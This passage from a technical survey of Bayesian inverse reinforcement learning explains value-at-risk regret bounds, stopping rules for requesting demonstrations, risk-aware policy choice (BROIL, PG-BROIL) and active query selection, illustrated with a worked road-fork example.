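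The fork shows that this bound can be too high or too low. From one trip on the long road, the learner estimates $\mu^*$ as $(4, 0)$. The short road's feature expectations are $(2, 0.3)$, so the bound on its regret is 2. The reward that attains this bound is $w = (1, 0)$, which describes someone who enjoys every extra step. Under the three candidates that the learner considers possible, the short road's regret is at most 0.19 in the same units. For the long road, the bound is 0 because the policy matches the demonstration exactly. But if $m = 0$, the local made a mistake and the long road's regret is 2.

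Estimating $\mu^*$ from recorded trips also brings back the problem of luck in the feature counts, and the estimate requires complete trajectories.

### A quantile of the posterior regret

Brown and Niekum's main proposal uses the posterior to concentrate on rewards that could plausibly explain the demonstrations. Their measure is the value at risk (VaR) of the regret. At level $\alpha$, this is the smallest number $z$ for which

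$$P\big(\mathrm{regret}(\pi, w) \le z \mid D\big) \ge \alpha,$$

where $D$ now stands for the demonstrations. For the long road after one trip, the VaR is 0.5 at level 0.9 and 2 at level 0.95.

With a continuous range of rewards, the learner estimates the VaR by sampling:

1. Draw $N$ weight vectors from the posterior, keeping $\|w\|_1 = 1$.
2. For each one, compute the value of its optimal policy and subtract the value of the policy being tested.
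3. Sort the $N$ regrets from smallest to largest.
4. Return the regret in position $k$, where $k$ is somewhat higher than $\alpha N$.

The second step adds little computation. Brown (2020) points out in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a sampler like PolicyWalk has already computed the optimal values. The tested policy's feature expectations are the same under every reward, so the learner computes them once, and each sample then needs only a dot product.

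The fourth step allows for sampling error. With 1,000 samples and $\alpha = 0.95$, the obvious choice is the 950th regret, but this falls below the true quantile about half the time. The number of samples below the true quantile follows a binomial distribution with mean 950 and standard deviation 6.9. To be 95% confident of reaching the quantile, the learner uses

$$k = \left\lceil \alpha N + 1.645\sqrt{N\alpha(1-\alpha)} - \tfrac12 \right\rceil = \lceil 950 + 11.3 - 0.5 \rceil = 961.$$

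The 95% level $\alpha$ concerns uncertainty about the reward, which only more evidence can reduce, while the 95% confidence concerns simulation error, which a longer run can reduce. The formula assumes independent samples. If 1,000 correlated samples contain only as much information as 100 independent ones, the learner should use about the 99th percentile of its sorted list instead of the 96th.

This bound compares the policy with the best policy for each reward, rather than with the demonstrator as the feature-count bound does. It therefore allows for the demonstrator's mistakes, and it works with fragments of trajectories or even isolated choices.

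### How tight the bounds were

In experiments published in 2018, Brown and Niekum compared the bounds on 200 random 9-by-9 grids. Each cell had one of eight terrains with unknown rewards. A move went sideways 30% of the time, and the discount factor was 0.9. The demonstrations were optimal runs of 100 steps, and the policy under test came from one of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms.

| Bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Grids where the bound held |
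|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at level 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 98% |
| VaR at level 0.99 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.6 | 63.8 | 47.5 | 100% |

They calculate that the Hoeffding-style bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94, which the VaR bound reached with one. With the discount factor and confidence level they describe, the Hoeffding-style bound from one demonstration is 102, not 142.6, and it would need about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94. This hardly changes the comparison. The best and worst terrains in these grids differ in reward by at most 1, so no policy can have a regret above 10. The Hoeffding-style bound therefore needs over a hundred demonstrations to fall below 10 and rule out any possible regret.

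The VaR bound is so much tighter partly because it assumes more. The researchers drew the true weights from the same uniform prior that the learner used, so a correctly calculated bound should hold in at least about 95% of grids. The 98% shows that the method worked when its assumptions were met. After nine demonstrations, the bound also held more than 95% of the time for policies much worse than the learner's, even those that took a wrong action in over three quarters of the cells.

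Brown and Niekum's implementation departs from Bayes' rule by removing duplicate state-action pairs from the demonstrations, because pairs that appeared much more often than others distorted the results. This also discards the evidence that a demonstrator's error rate provides. Six short trips and four long ones at the fork would become one of each, and the posterior probability of $m = 5$ would fall from 0.93 to 0.66. The loss matters for noisy demonstrators but little for perfect ones, who make no errors.

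A second experiment tested whether the bounds could rank policies. In a simple highway simulator, the learner received one 100-step demonstration in which the car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. Brown and Niekum computed bounds for three hand-made policies, averaged over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | VaR bound, level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
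| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Changes lanes at random, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-count bound ranks the safe policy last, below the one that hits cars on purpose. The driver is in some lane at every step but collides only occasionally, so the largest difference in feature counts from the demonstration is the time the safe policy spends in the right lane. The VaR bound ranks all three policies correctly because the posterior over rewards is inferred from the demonstrator's choices. A demonstrator who avoids cars but shows no steady preference among the lanes probably cares about collisions.

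Upper bounds rank policies only indirectly. The first two VaR bounds are close, and a policy with a higher bound may still be better under most plausible rewards. The joint comparison from the previous section shows directly which of two policies is better.

### When are there enough demonstrations?

Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned from demonstrations how to lift a patient out of bed. If the bound on its regret is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations before anyone relies on it. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2024) turns this into a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the learner updates the posterior, finds the optimal policy for the most probable reward and computes the VaR bound on that policy's regret. It stops once the bound is at or below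 a chosen threshold.

Suppose the learner at the fork plans to take the long road and sees one local after another take it. The learner can compute the VaR exactly because there are only three candidates.

| Long trips seen | Probability that the long road is best | VaR of its regret, level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0 |

With a threshold of 1, it stops after two trips. There is still a 14% chance that it has chosen the wrong road, but almost all of that probability is on $m = 5$, where the wrong road is only slightly worse.

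A threshold in raw reward units is hard for most people to interpret, so Trinh and colleagues divide the policy's regret by that of a policy that acts at random. A normalised regret of 0.3 means the policy loses 30% as much reward as random behaviour would. Usefully, neither rescaling the reward nor potential shaping changes this ratio. But it can hide how much reward a mistake loses. At the fork, a random traveller takes the wrong road half the time, so always taking the wrong road has a normalised regret of 2, whether the mistake loses 0.5 or 4 units of reward. With a threshold of 0.3, the learner would have to see four long trips before stopping.

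In simulations with a grid, a driving task and two continuous control tasks, Trinh and colleagues compared this rule with two simpler ones. The first stops when the learned policy has not changed for several demonstrations. The second sets some demonstrations aside and stops when the learned policy reproduces them all. On the grid and driving tasks, the true regret was almost always below the threshold when the regret rule stopped, and the rule rarely failed to stop when it could have. The unchanged-policy rule sometimes needed fewer demonstrations but was much less reliable, since uninformative demonstrations can also leave a policy unchanged. With suboptimal demonstrations added, the regret rule stopped too early less than 5% of the time until they made up about 20% of the total.

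They also ran a study in which 11 people gave demonstrations one at a time through an online interface, without knowing which rule was in use. The regret rule had a threshold of 0.3 at level 0.95. Participants rated how well each final policy matched what they intended, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Regret bound | Unchanged policy | Held-out demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| States demonstrated, grid | 22% | 45% | 64% |
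| States demonstrated, driving | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Rating, grid | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Rating, driving | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The reduction in demonstrations was statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People also needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrators, even though 14% of people's choices on the grid and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. They may have needed fewer because they chose informative ones. These results are encouraging evidence that the rule saves effort, but weaker evidence for the bound itself, because a good rating doesn't show that regret was below 0.3, and 11 people are too few to test a 95% guarantee.

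Checking after every demonstration also increases the risk of stopping too soon. The posterior probability means the same thing whenever the learner stops, but the 95% confidence about sampling error applies to a single check. A learner that checks 20 times has 20 chances to draw an unusually favourable set of samples. Drawing more samples at each check reduces this risk.

Trinh and colleagues also propose stopping when the policy beats a known baseline by a chosen percentage, defined as the gain in value divided by the baseline's value. This is harder to defend, because the percentage changes under potential shaping and has the wrong sign when the baseline's value is negative. If $m = 5$ and the baseline is the long road, which has value $-4$, switching to the short road gains 0.5, but the formula gives $-12.5\%$.

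Other researchers have set similar targets. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) infers a constraint, such as a limit on speed, that is at least as strict as the demonstrator's with a chosen probability. It then asks whether a policy that obeys this constraint can still earn enough reward, and requests more demonstrations if not. Bajgar and colleagues call a policy "probably approximately correct" if its regret is at most $\epsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$, which is the same as requiring a VaR of at most $\epsilon$ at level $1-\delta$. They check this state by state, using the fact that

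$$\mathrm{regret}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,\pi(s_t))\big)\right].$$

If no single action loses more than $\epsilon(1-\gamma)$, the discounted losses add up to at most $\epsilon$. This condition is stricter than necessary because it limits losses in rarely visited states as tightly as losses in common ones.

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the VaR bound to decide which demonstrations to request as well as when to stop.

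### What the bound depends on

Unlike a Hoeffding-style guarantee, which holds for every reward in its class, a VaR bound is reliable only if the posterior is. With equal priors, the short road has a VaR of 4 at level 0.95 after one trip on the long road. With a prior probability of 0.01 on $m = 20$ and the rest split equally, the posterior probability of $m = 20$ would be 0.04 after the same trip, and the short road's VaR would be 0. The bound also depends on the model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum found that it was often too low when they assumed that noisy demonstrators were nearly perfect.

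Enough demonstrations will outweigh the prior at the fork, but not when the environment changes. If the chance of the commuter's boots getting muddy rises to 0.5, Anna's program puts a bound of 0 on the regret of always taking the long road, and Ben's puts a bound of 0 on the regret of always taking the short one. At least one of these bounds is wrong, yet a stopping rule would make both programs stop requesting demonstrations.

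The unit of reward also affects the bound. The table keeps the posterior from one long trip and changes only the unit.

| Unit of reward | VaR of short road, level 0.95 | VaR of long road, level 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| A step costs 1 | 4 | 2 |
| $\lVert w \rVert_1 = 1$ | 0.19 | 2 |
| A random traveller's regret is 1 | 2 | 2 |

Someone choosing the road with the lower bound would take the long road in the first row and the short road in the second, and would have no preference in the third. Setting $\|w\|_1 = 1$ can also make a policy's regret differ between rewards that we could not distinguish with any demonstration. On the commuter's original roads, always taking the long road has a regret of 6.5 under both the boots reward and the road reward. After normalisation, the regret is 1.1 under the boots reward and 2.8 under the road reward, because their weights have different totals. Dividing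 by a random policy's regret avoids this particular problem, because it gives 2 in both cases.

A policy's low-percentile return can reveal a problem that its expected return does not. In the Breakout experiment from *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, the do-nothing policy had a high expected return, but its 5th-percentile return was much lower than that of even the weakest partly trained policy, which scored only 2 points on average.

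But a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses beyond it. After one trip on the short road, the posterior probability of $m = 20$ is 0.012, so the short road's VaR at level 0.95 is 0 despite the small chance of a regret of 4. The VaR would still be 0 if that regret were 400 with the same probability. Brown and Niekum note that their method can use other risk measures instead of VaR, including the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average regret over the worst 5% of the posterior. The CVaR is about 0.95 when the possible regret is 4 and about 95 when it is 400.

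## Choosing a policy while the reward is uncertain

Usually no policy is best under every candidate reward, so a learner that can measure a policy's regret still needs a rule for weighing losses under one candidate against losses under another. The most obvious rule is to minimise the average regret over the posterior, which is no harder than planning with a single known reward.

### Planning with the average reward

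Ramachandran and Amir proved that the optimal policy for the posterior mean reward has the lowest expected regret. If the weights have posterior mean $\bar w$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{regret}(\pi, w)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi'} w\cdot\mu(\pi')\Big] - \bar w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so minimising expected regret means maximising $\bar w\cdot\mu(\pi)$, the value of $\pi$ under the weights $\bar w$. The proof assumes that value is linear in the weights, but the posterior can have any shape.

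After one local takes the long road at the fork, the mean mud penalty is 14.6. This is above the break-even point of 6.7, so the learner takes the long road. As before, normalising the weights would reverse the choice.

Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for any norm of the vector of losses, which has one loss per starting state, but their argument works only for norms that add the losses up. If the norm is the largest loss, its expected value also depends on whether the losses in different states occur under the same candidate reward, and the mean reward contains no information about that.

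### When the average contradicts the demonstrations

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim objected that the posterior mean is an average that includes infinitely many rewards that conflict with the observed behaviour. They recommended using the most probable reward instead, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward.

The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward can contradict the demonstration, even when the priors are centred on the true rewards. One example is a chain of five states with a discount factor of 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while the other returns to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 between them. The demonstrator chooses the first action in every state, which is optimal. The learner knows the three middle rewards and that the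 other two lie between 0 and 1. Its priors are Gaussians centred on the true values, with a standard deviation of 1. The optimal policy for the posterior mean keeps the agent at the left end once it gets there, which the demonstrator's policy does not do. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) reward gives the right policy.

The prior explains much of this. Moving right from the left end is optimal only if the right end's reward is at least 3.9 times the left end's. When the priors are truncated to the range from 0 to 1, their means are 0.47 and 0.54, far from that ratio, and five observed actions don't shift them enough. The priors' peaks are exactly at the true rewards, which favors the MAP estimate. But Choi and Kim also tried a uniform prior, which has no peak, and there the mean did worse while the MAP reward still gave the right policy.

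The mean-reward policy minimises the average loss over every reward the learner considers possible, including those under which the demonstrator made a mistake. The MAP policy is optimal for one reward, usually one that makes the demonstrations look sensible. The conflict between them would disappear if the learner were sure that a fully demonstrated policy was optimal. The rewards that make a given policy optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and any average of them satisfies the same inequalities, so the demonstrated policy would also be optimal for the mean reward.

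The MAP reward can also contradict the demonstrations. Under the earlier prior that gave $m = 20$ a probability of 0.1, the most probable penalty after one long trip is 5, so the MAP policy takes the short road and has an expected regret of 1.22. The mean penalty is 8.7, so the mean-reward policy takes the long road, as the local did, and has an expected regret of 0.60. Ramachandran and Amir warned that a MAP estimate can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks.

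Choi and Kim's experiments favour the MAP reward, though less consistently than they suggest. On grids with the correct Gaussian prior, it lost less value than the posterior mean in all four settings where they could compute both (0.16 against 2.21 in the smallest). With a uniform prior, it lost less in three settings but more in the fourth (1.63 against 0.35). An exact posterior mean cannot do worse on average when the prior and the model of the demonstrator are right, so something else must explain the Gaussian results. Possible explanations are that the simulated demonstrators were optimal instead of Boltzmann, that the mean came from a slowly converging sampler, and that there were only ten data sets.

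A car-racing task shows how much a small difference in reward weights can matter. The demonstrator liked speed a little and reached the goal in about 20 steps. The MAP and mean estimates both put too much weight on speed, the mean slightly more. The MAP policy took 25 steps, and the mean policy took 33 because it spent longer driving fast around the track.

### Planning for the worst reward

A learner can also do without a posterior and prepare for the worst reward that the features allow. Syed and Schapire define every feature so that more of it is better, require the weights to be nonnegative and add up to 1, and solve

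$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{w}\; w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big),$$

where $\mu_E$ is the demonstrator's feature expectations and $\pi$ may be a random choice among several policies. This is a zero-sum game, so its value stays the same if the opponent has to choose the weights first. The learner could then answer with the optimal policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator. The value of the game is therefore never negative.

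"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" presents an algorithm that keeps a weight for each feature. In each round, the algorithm finds the optimal policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the demonstrator. At the end, it picks one of the policies from all the rounds at random. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

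"A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning" tests its algorithm in a driving simulator. One demonstrator drove fast and had 1.1 collisions per second. The algorithm learned to drive equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second, while Abbeel and Ng's method had the same collision rate as the demonstrator. A second demonstrator drove slowly and hit cars on purpose. The algorithm then drove at medium speed without collisions, exactly as it did with no demonstrator. Its improvement over the second demonstrator came from prior knowledge of which features were good, not from the demonstrations.

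Neither road at the fork is better on both features, so that knowledge doesn't help. If locals take the short road on six trips out of ten, the worst-case learner does the same. Taking it more often would mean more mud than the locals meet, and taking it less often would mean more steps. In either case, the opponent would put all the weight on the feature that got worse. The learner copies the locals' errors because it never uses their choices as evidence about the weights.

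Matching how often the demonstrator visits each state creates another weakness. In *ROIL*, Doko, Yang and colleagues (2024) consider a person who demonstrates the right action once in every state. Copying those actions is enough to act optimally, but LPAL, a linear-programming version of the worst-case approach, can fail because it tries to reproduce the recorded visits. ROIL instead considers every policy that agrees with the recorded actions and minimises the largest regret against any of them. To make it less conservative, Doko and colleagues suggest considering only reward weights under which the demonstrator is nearly optimal, which restores some of what a posterior provides.

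### BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, proposed a compromise called BROIL. It chooses the policy that maximises

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)],$$

where $\psi$ is a measure of performance, such as the policy's expected return under the reward $R$. The CVaR term is the average of $\psi$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of the posterior. The user sets $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. At 1, BROIL plans with the mean reward, and at 0 it considers only the worst cases. The level $\alpha$ determines how extreme those cases are.

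Brown and colleagues use CVaR because finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is likely to exist. CVaR leads to a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Let $r_1,\dots,r_N$ be sampled rewards with probabilities $p_i$, and let $u(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return under sample $i$ is then $r_i\cdot u$, and the program is

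$$\max_{u,\,\sigma,\,z}\;\; \lambda\sum_i p_i\, r_i\cdot u + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)$$

subject to $u \ge 0$, $z_i \ge 0$, $z_i \ge \sigma - r_i\cdot u$ and, for every state $s$,

$$\sum_a u(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a} P(s\mid s',a)\,u(s',a).$$

The last constraint makes the visits consistent with the environment, where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. At the solution, $\sigma$ is the threshold for the worst cases, and $z_i$ is how far sample $i$ falls below it. Dividing $u(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in that state. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

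Suppose one local has taken the short road at the fork, so the posterior is 0.579, 0.409 and 0.012. The short road's return is −2, −3.5 or −8, and the long road's is always −4. At level 0.95, $\sigma$ for the short road is −3.5, and only $m = 20$ falls below it, by 4.5. The CVaR is

$$-3.5 - \frac{0.0118 \times 4.5}{0.05} = -4.56.$$

| Measure | Short road | Long road | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
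| Mean return | −2.68 | −4 | Short |
| Average return in the worst 5% | −4.56 | −4 | Long |

Unlike the CVaR learner, the mean-reward learner follows the local. With BROIL's mixture, the learner takes the short road if $\lambda$ is above 0.30.

### Return or regret

The choice of $\psi$ can matter as much as $\lambda$. Brown and colleagues also consider the policy's return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward, which they call baseline regret. If the local's short trip is the baseline, the short road scores 0 under every candidate. The long road scores −2 if $m = 0$, and that candidate has a probability of 0.58, so the long road's CVaR is −2. The cautious learner now takes the short road. Measuring regret against the best policy leads to the same choice, because the average regret in the worst 5% is 0.95 for the short road and 2 for the long one. The mean-reward policy is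 the same in every case, since the quantity subtracted doesn't depend on the learner's policy.

Brown and colleagues found a similar contrast on a grid of red and white cells. One demonstration reached the exit without touching red, which left the penalty for red uncertain. The mean-reward policy took a shortcut through red from places the demonstrator never visited. With $\lambda = 0$, the policy based on baseline regret avoided red, but the policy based on return still crossed one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and a longer route crosses more of them.

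CVaR of return can also depend on parts of the reward that no demonstration reveals. Suppose that under $m = 20$ the traveller also receives 10 for arriving, whichever road they took. The choice probabilities and regrets stay the same. But the short road's return under $m = 20$ rises from −8 to 2, so its worst 5% now averages −3.5, and the cautious learner switches to it. Measuring regret against the demonstrator or the best policy avoids this problem because the 10 cancels.

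In the grid experiment, BROIL beat LPAL and maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on both average return and CVaR. This is weak evidence that BROIL's policy behaves better, because the researchers scored all the policies on the same posterior that BROIL had used to optimise its own. They also warn that BROIL doesn't guarantee safety.

### PG-BROIL

The linear program needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed both requirements by using policy gradients, which adjust a policy's parameters to make actions with good outcomes more likely. Each round of their method, PG-BROIL, has four steps:

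1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Score those trajectories under every sampled reward, which gives an estimated return $v_i$ for each.
3. Find $\sigma$ by trying each $v_i$ in turn.
4. Update the policy, multiplying the gradient for each recorded action by

$$\sum_i p_i\,A_i(s,a)\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}\{v_i \le \sigma\}\Big).$$

$A_i$ is the action's advantage under reward sample $i$. The indicator is 1 for the rewards under which the policy currently does worst. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, those rewards count 21 times as much as the others. Scoring the same trajectories under many sampled rewards takes more computation but no more experience in the environment.

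In a navigation task, crossing a grey region was slightly beneficial on average but had a 5% chance of being disastrous. Policies with high $\lambda$ crossed the region, while those with low $\lambda$ took a longer route around it. Training became unstable near $\lambda = 0$, where the policy did worse than the one for $\lambda = 0.2$ on both average return and CVaR.

Javed and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, using only three comparisons between pairs of demonstrations. PG-BROIL collected 8.4 pieces per episode on average. Bayesian REX, which used the same kind of posterior but planned with its mean, collected 1.6. The mean reward gave about as much credit for staying in the white area as for picking up rubbish, so the robot had little incentive to collect any. Many of the sampled rewards penalised the white area, and PG-BROIL's policy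 had to do well under those too, so it could not simply stay there. However, the PG-BROIL figure is for the best value of $\lambda$, and identifying that value in this way requires access to the true reward.

### What caution gained on random grids

In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared mean-reward and CVaR policies on the 100 random grids from their calibration test. They scaled the scores so that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100. The last two columns of the table use ValueWalk's posterior samples, which are close to exact. Scores in those columns can exceed 100 because a policy can earn more under some rewards in the posterior than under the true one.

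| Policy | True return | Mean return over posterior | Average return in worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Optimal for true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With ValueWalk's near-exact samples, caution raised the worst-tenth return by 2.2 points and lowered the posterior mean return by 4.4, while the true return hardly changed. With QVIRL's approximation, caution raised the worst-tenth return by only 0.7 points and lowered the posterior mean return by 16.8 and the true return by 3.9. The standard errors are between about 1 and 4 points, so neither worst-tenth gain is clearly different from zero. QVIRL's cautious policy also scored 12.4 points below ValueWalk's in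 the worst tenth, so the researchers doubt that QVIRL represents the posterior's extremes accurately. Caution improved AVRIL's very poor policy on every measure, but it still did much worse than the others.

The policy that is optimal under the true reward scores badly under the posterior because it uses information that the learner lacks. The demonstrations miss most of each grid. Suppose an unvisited cell has a true reward of 2 and the agent can stay there. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth 20. The learner has only its prior for that cell, a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3, so it estimates that staying is worth −10 on average and about −63 when averaged over the worst tenth of cases. The optimal policy goes to the cell, while the learner avoids it and settles for something it has seen the demonstrator choose. A policy can therefore score badly under the posterior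 because it is bad, or only because the demonstrations don't cover the cells that make it good.

### The case against caution

Ramachandran and Amir's theorem implies that caution can never reduce expected regret. If the posterior is right, a designer who deploys many robots in many homes will do best on average by planning with the mean. The designer can also argue that a penalty of 20 already reflects how bad the mud is, so giving it extra weight counts the same harm twice. Brown and colleagues reply that one bad outcome can be catastrophic, as when a car finds an unfamiliar object in the road. They contrast this with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern, where a mistake would do little harm. Even for cars they don't recommend $\lambda = 0$, which might produce a car that never merges onto a busy motorway.

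A more practical objection to cautious policies is that they depend on the tail of the posterior, which learners estimate worst. In one experiment, Brown and colleagues used 2,000 samples and a risk level of 0.99, so the CVaR depended on about 20 of them. A policy that does well on those 20 may do worse on the tail of a new set of samples.

The tail is also sensitive to the prior, which can change the CVaR learner's choice. After one short trip, this learner takes the long road at the fork only if the posterior probability of $m = 20$ is above about 0.006. With a prior of one third on each candidate, that probability is 0.012, so the learner takes the long road. With a prior below 0.19 on $m = 20$ and the rest split equally between the other two candidates, it would take the short road. The mean-reward learner takes the short road in both cases.

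A second short trip lowers the posterior probability of $m = 20$ to 0.0003, and the cautious learner then also takes the short road at the fork.

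## Choosing which demonstrations to ask for

At the fork, one more short trip was enough to make the cautious learner and the mean-reward learner agree. A learner that can ask for demonstrations doesn't have to wait for such a trip by chance. In active inverse reinforcement learning, the learner repeatedly picks a situation, asks the demonstrator to act in it and updates the posterior. Each request, called a query, can be for a single action in one state or a whole trajectory from a chosen starting state. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a person may find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label many unrelated snapshots.

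Letting the learner choose which demonstrations to ask for doesn't bias the posterior. The learner chooses each query using only data it already has, so, given that data, the probability of the query is the same under every candidate reward and cancels out of Bayes' rule, as known transition probabilities do.

### Learning the reward or learning a policy

The best query depends on whether the aim is to learn the reward itself or to find a policy with low regret. Much of the uncertainty about the reward may not matter for finding a low-regret policy.

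Suppose the learner again gives equal probability to mud penalties of 0, 5 and 20, and can ask one local with $\beta = 1$ for one choice. It can ask about the original fork, where the chance of slipping is 0.3, or about an otherwise identical fork where everyone on the short road slips. The learner will only travel through the original fork, where its expected regret is 0.83 before it asks.

| Where the learner asks | Information about $m$ | Information about which road is better at the original fork | Expected regret there afterwards |
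|---|---|---|---|
| Original fork | 0.46 bits | 0.42 bits | 0.17 |
| Fork with a certain slip | 0.63 bits | 0.23 bits | 0.24 |

Someone who wants to know how much people mind mud should ask about the certain slip. The answer mostly separates $m = 0$ from the other two candidates. But the same road is best at the original fork whether $m = 0$ or $m = 5$, so a learner that only has to choose a road there should ask about that fork instead.

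The score in the last column of the table seems ideal for a learner that needs a policy, but the learner must compute the new posterior, the new best policy and its expected regret for every possible answer to every possible query. This is easy with three candidates and two roads, but on a 10-by-10 grid, Bajgar and colleagues needed about five minutes to sample a single posterior. Practical query rules therefore use scores that the learner can compute from the posterior it already has. Under these rules, the learner also chooses each query as if it were the last.

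### Uncertainty about the demonstrator's policy

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the first of these rules. Each candidate reward implies a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ that the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$, so the posterior over rewards gives a distribution over that probability. The rule divides the range from 0 to 1 into $K$ equal bins $I_k$, computes the entropy of the distribution over bins, and averages it over actions:

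$$\bar H(s) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal A|}\sum_{a}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mu_{sa}(k)\,\log \mu_{sa}(k), \qquad \mu_{sa}(k) = P\big(\pi(a\mid s)\in I_k \mid D\big).$$

The learner queries the state with the highest score.

In one test, the demonstrator moved along a line of 21 positions from −1 to 1 towards a peak at 0.15. The first demonstrations covered only the three positions at each end. The learner then requested demonstrations at 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, after which it had the right policy everywhere. These requests are close to bisection, the standard way of finding a point by repeatedly halving an interval.

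On a 15-by-15 grid where only the goal's position was unknown, the rule matched the accuracy of random queries with about a third as many samples. It had no clear advantage on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell's reward was unrelated to the others. Lopes and colleagues explain that a query is most useful when the answer also narrows down what the demonstrator would do in other states, which requires the rewards of different states to be related.

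The rule can also waste queries on states where the best action is already certain. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with $\beta = 2$ and two actions in each of two states. In the settled state, one action is worth either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth 1. In the open state, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1, so either could be better or they could be equal. They calculate scores of 1.0 for the settled state and 0.86 for the open one, so the learner would query the settled state.

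Those scores treat every distinct probability as a separate outcome, whereas the published rule groups probabilities into bins. In the settled state, the demonstrator takes the better action with probability 0.9997 or 0.99999. With ten bins, both probabilities fall in the top bin, so the settled state scores 0 and the learner would correctly query the open state. The problem returns with noisier demonstrators. At $\beta = 0.25$, the two probabilities are 0.73 and 0.82, which fall in different bins, and the settled state scores 1.0 while the open state scores 0.44.

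### The regret at risk from each state

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* scores a state by how badly the learner's own policy might do from there. With $\pi$ as the optimal policy for the most probable reward, the score is the value at risk of its regret from state $s$:

$$\alpha(s) = \mathrm{VaR}_{0.95}\big(V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \mid D\big).$$

The learner queries the state with the highest score and stops when every score is below a chosen threshold. In one small grid, the learner could not avoid a blue feature from any state near the right-hand edge. Using the rule of Lopes and colleagues, it made its second query there, although the answer could not help it avoid blue. Using the VaR rule, it queried a state beside a yellow feature instead. The VaR rule also reduced regret faster than the earlier rule on 8-by-8 grids with 48 features. In a driving simulator, the VaR rule's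 queries shifted towards rare situations as the number of initial demonstrations grew.

Regret from a state includes mistakes that the policy makes later, so a state early in a path can have a high VaR even when the most serious mistake would happen further along. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, both actions in state A lead to state B. One earns 2 and the other −2, but the learner doesn't know which. In state B, one action earns 10 and the other −10, again without the learner knowing which, and the task ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, the VaR is $4 + 0.9 \times 20 = 22$ from A and 20 from B. (They print half these values, which gives the same order.) The learner asks about A because its VaR is higher. If the demonstrator's answer is reliable and both starting states are equally likely, this lowers expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas asking about B would have lowered it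 to 1.

The example depends on the demonstrator giving only one action per query. A whole trajectory from A would pass through B and show the action taken at both states. Another remedy is to score each state by its immediate regret, $V^*(s) - Q^*(s,\pi(s))$, which counts only the loss from the action taken there. Its VaR is 4 at A and 20 at B.

### Why unpredictable behaviour can be uninformative

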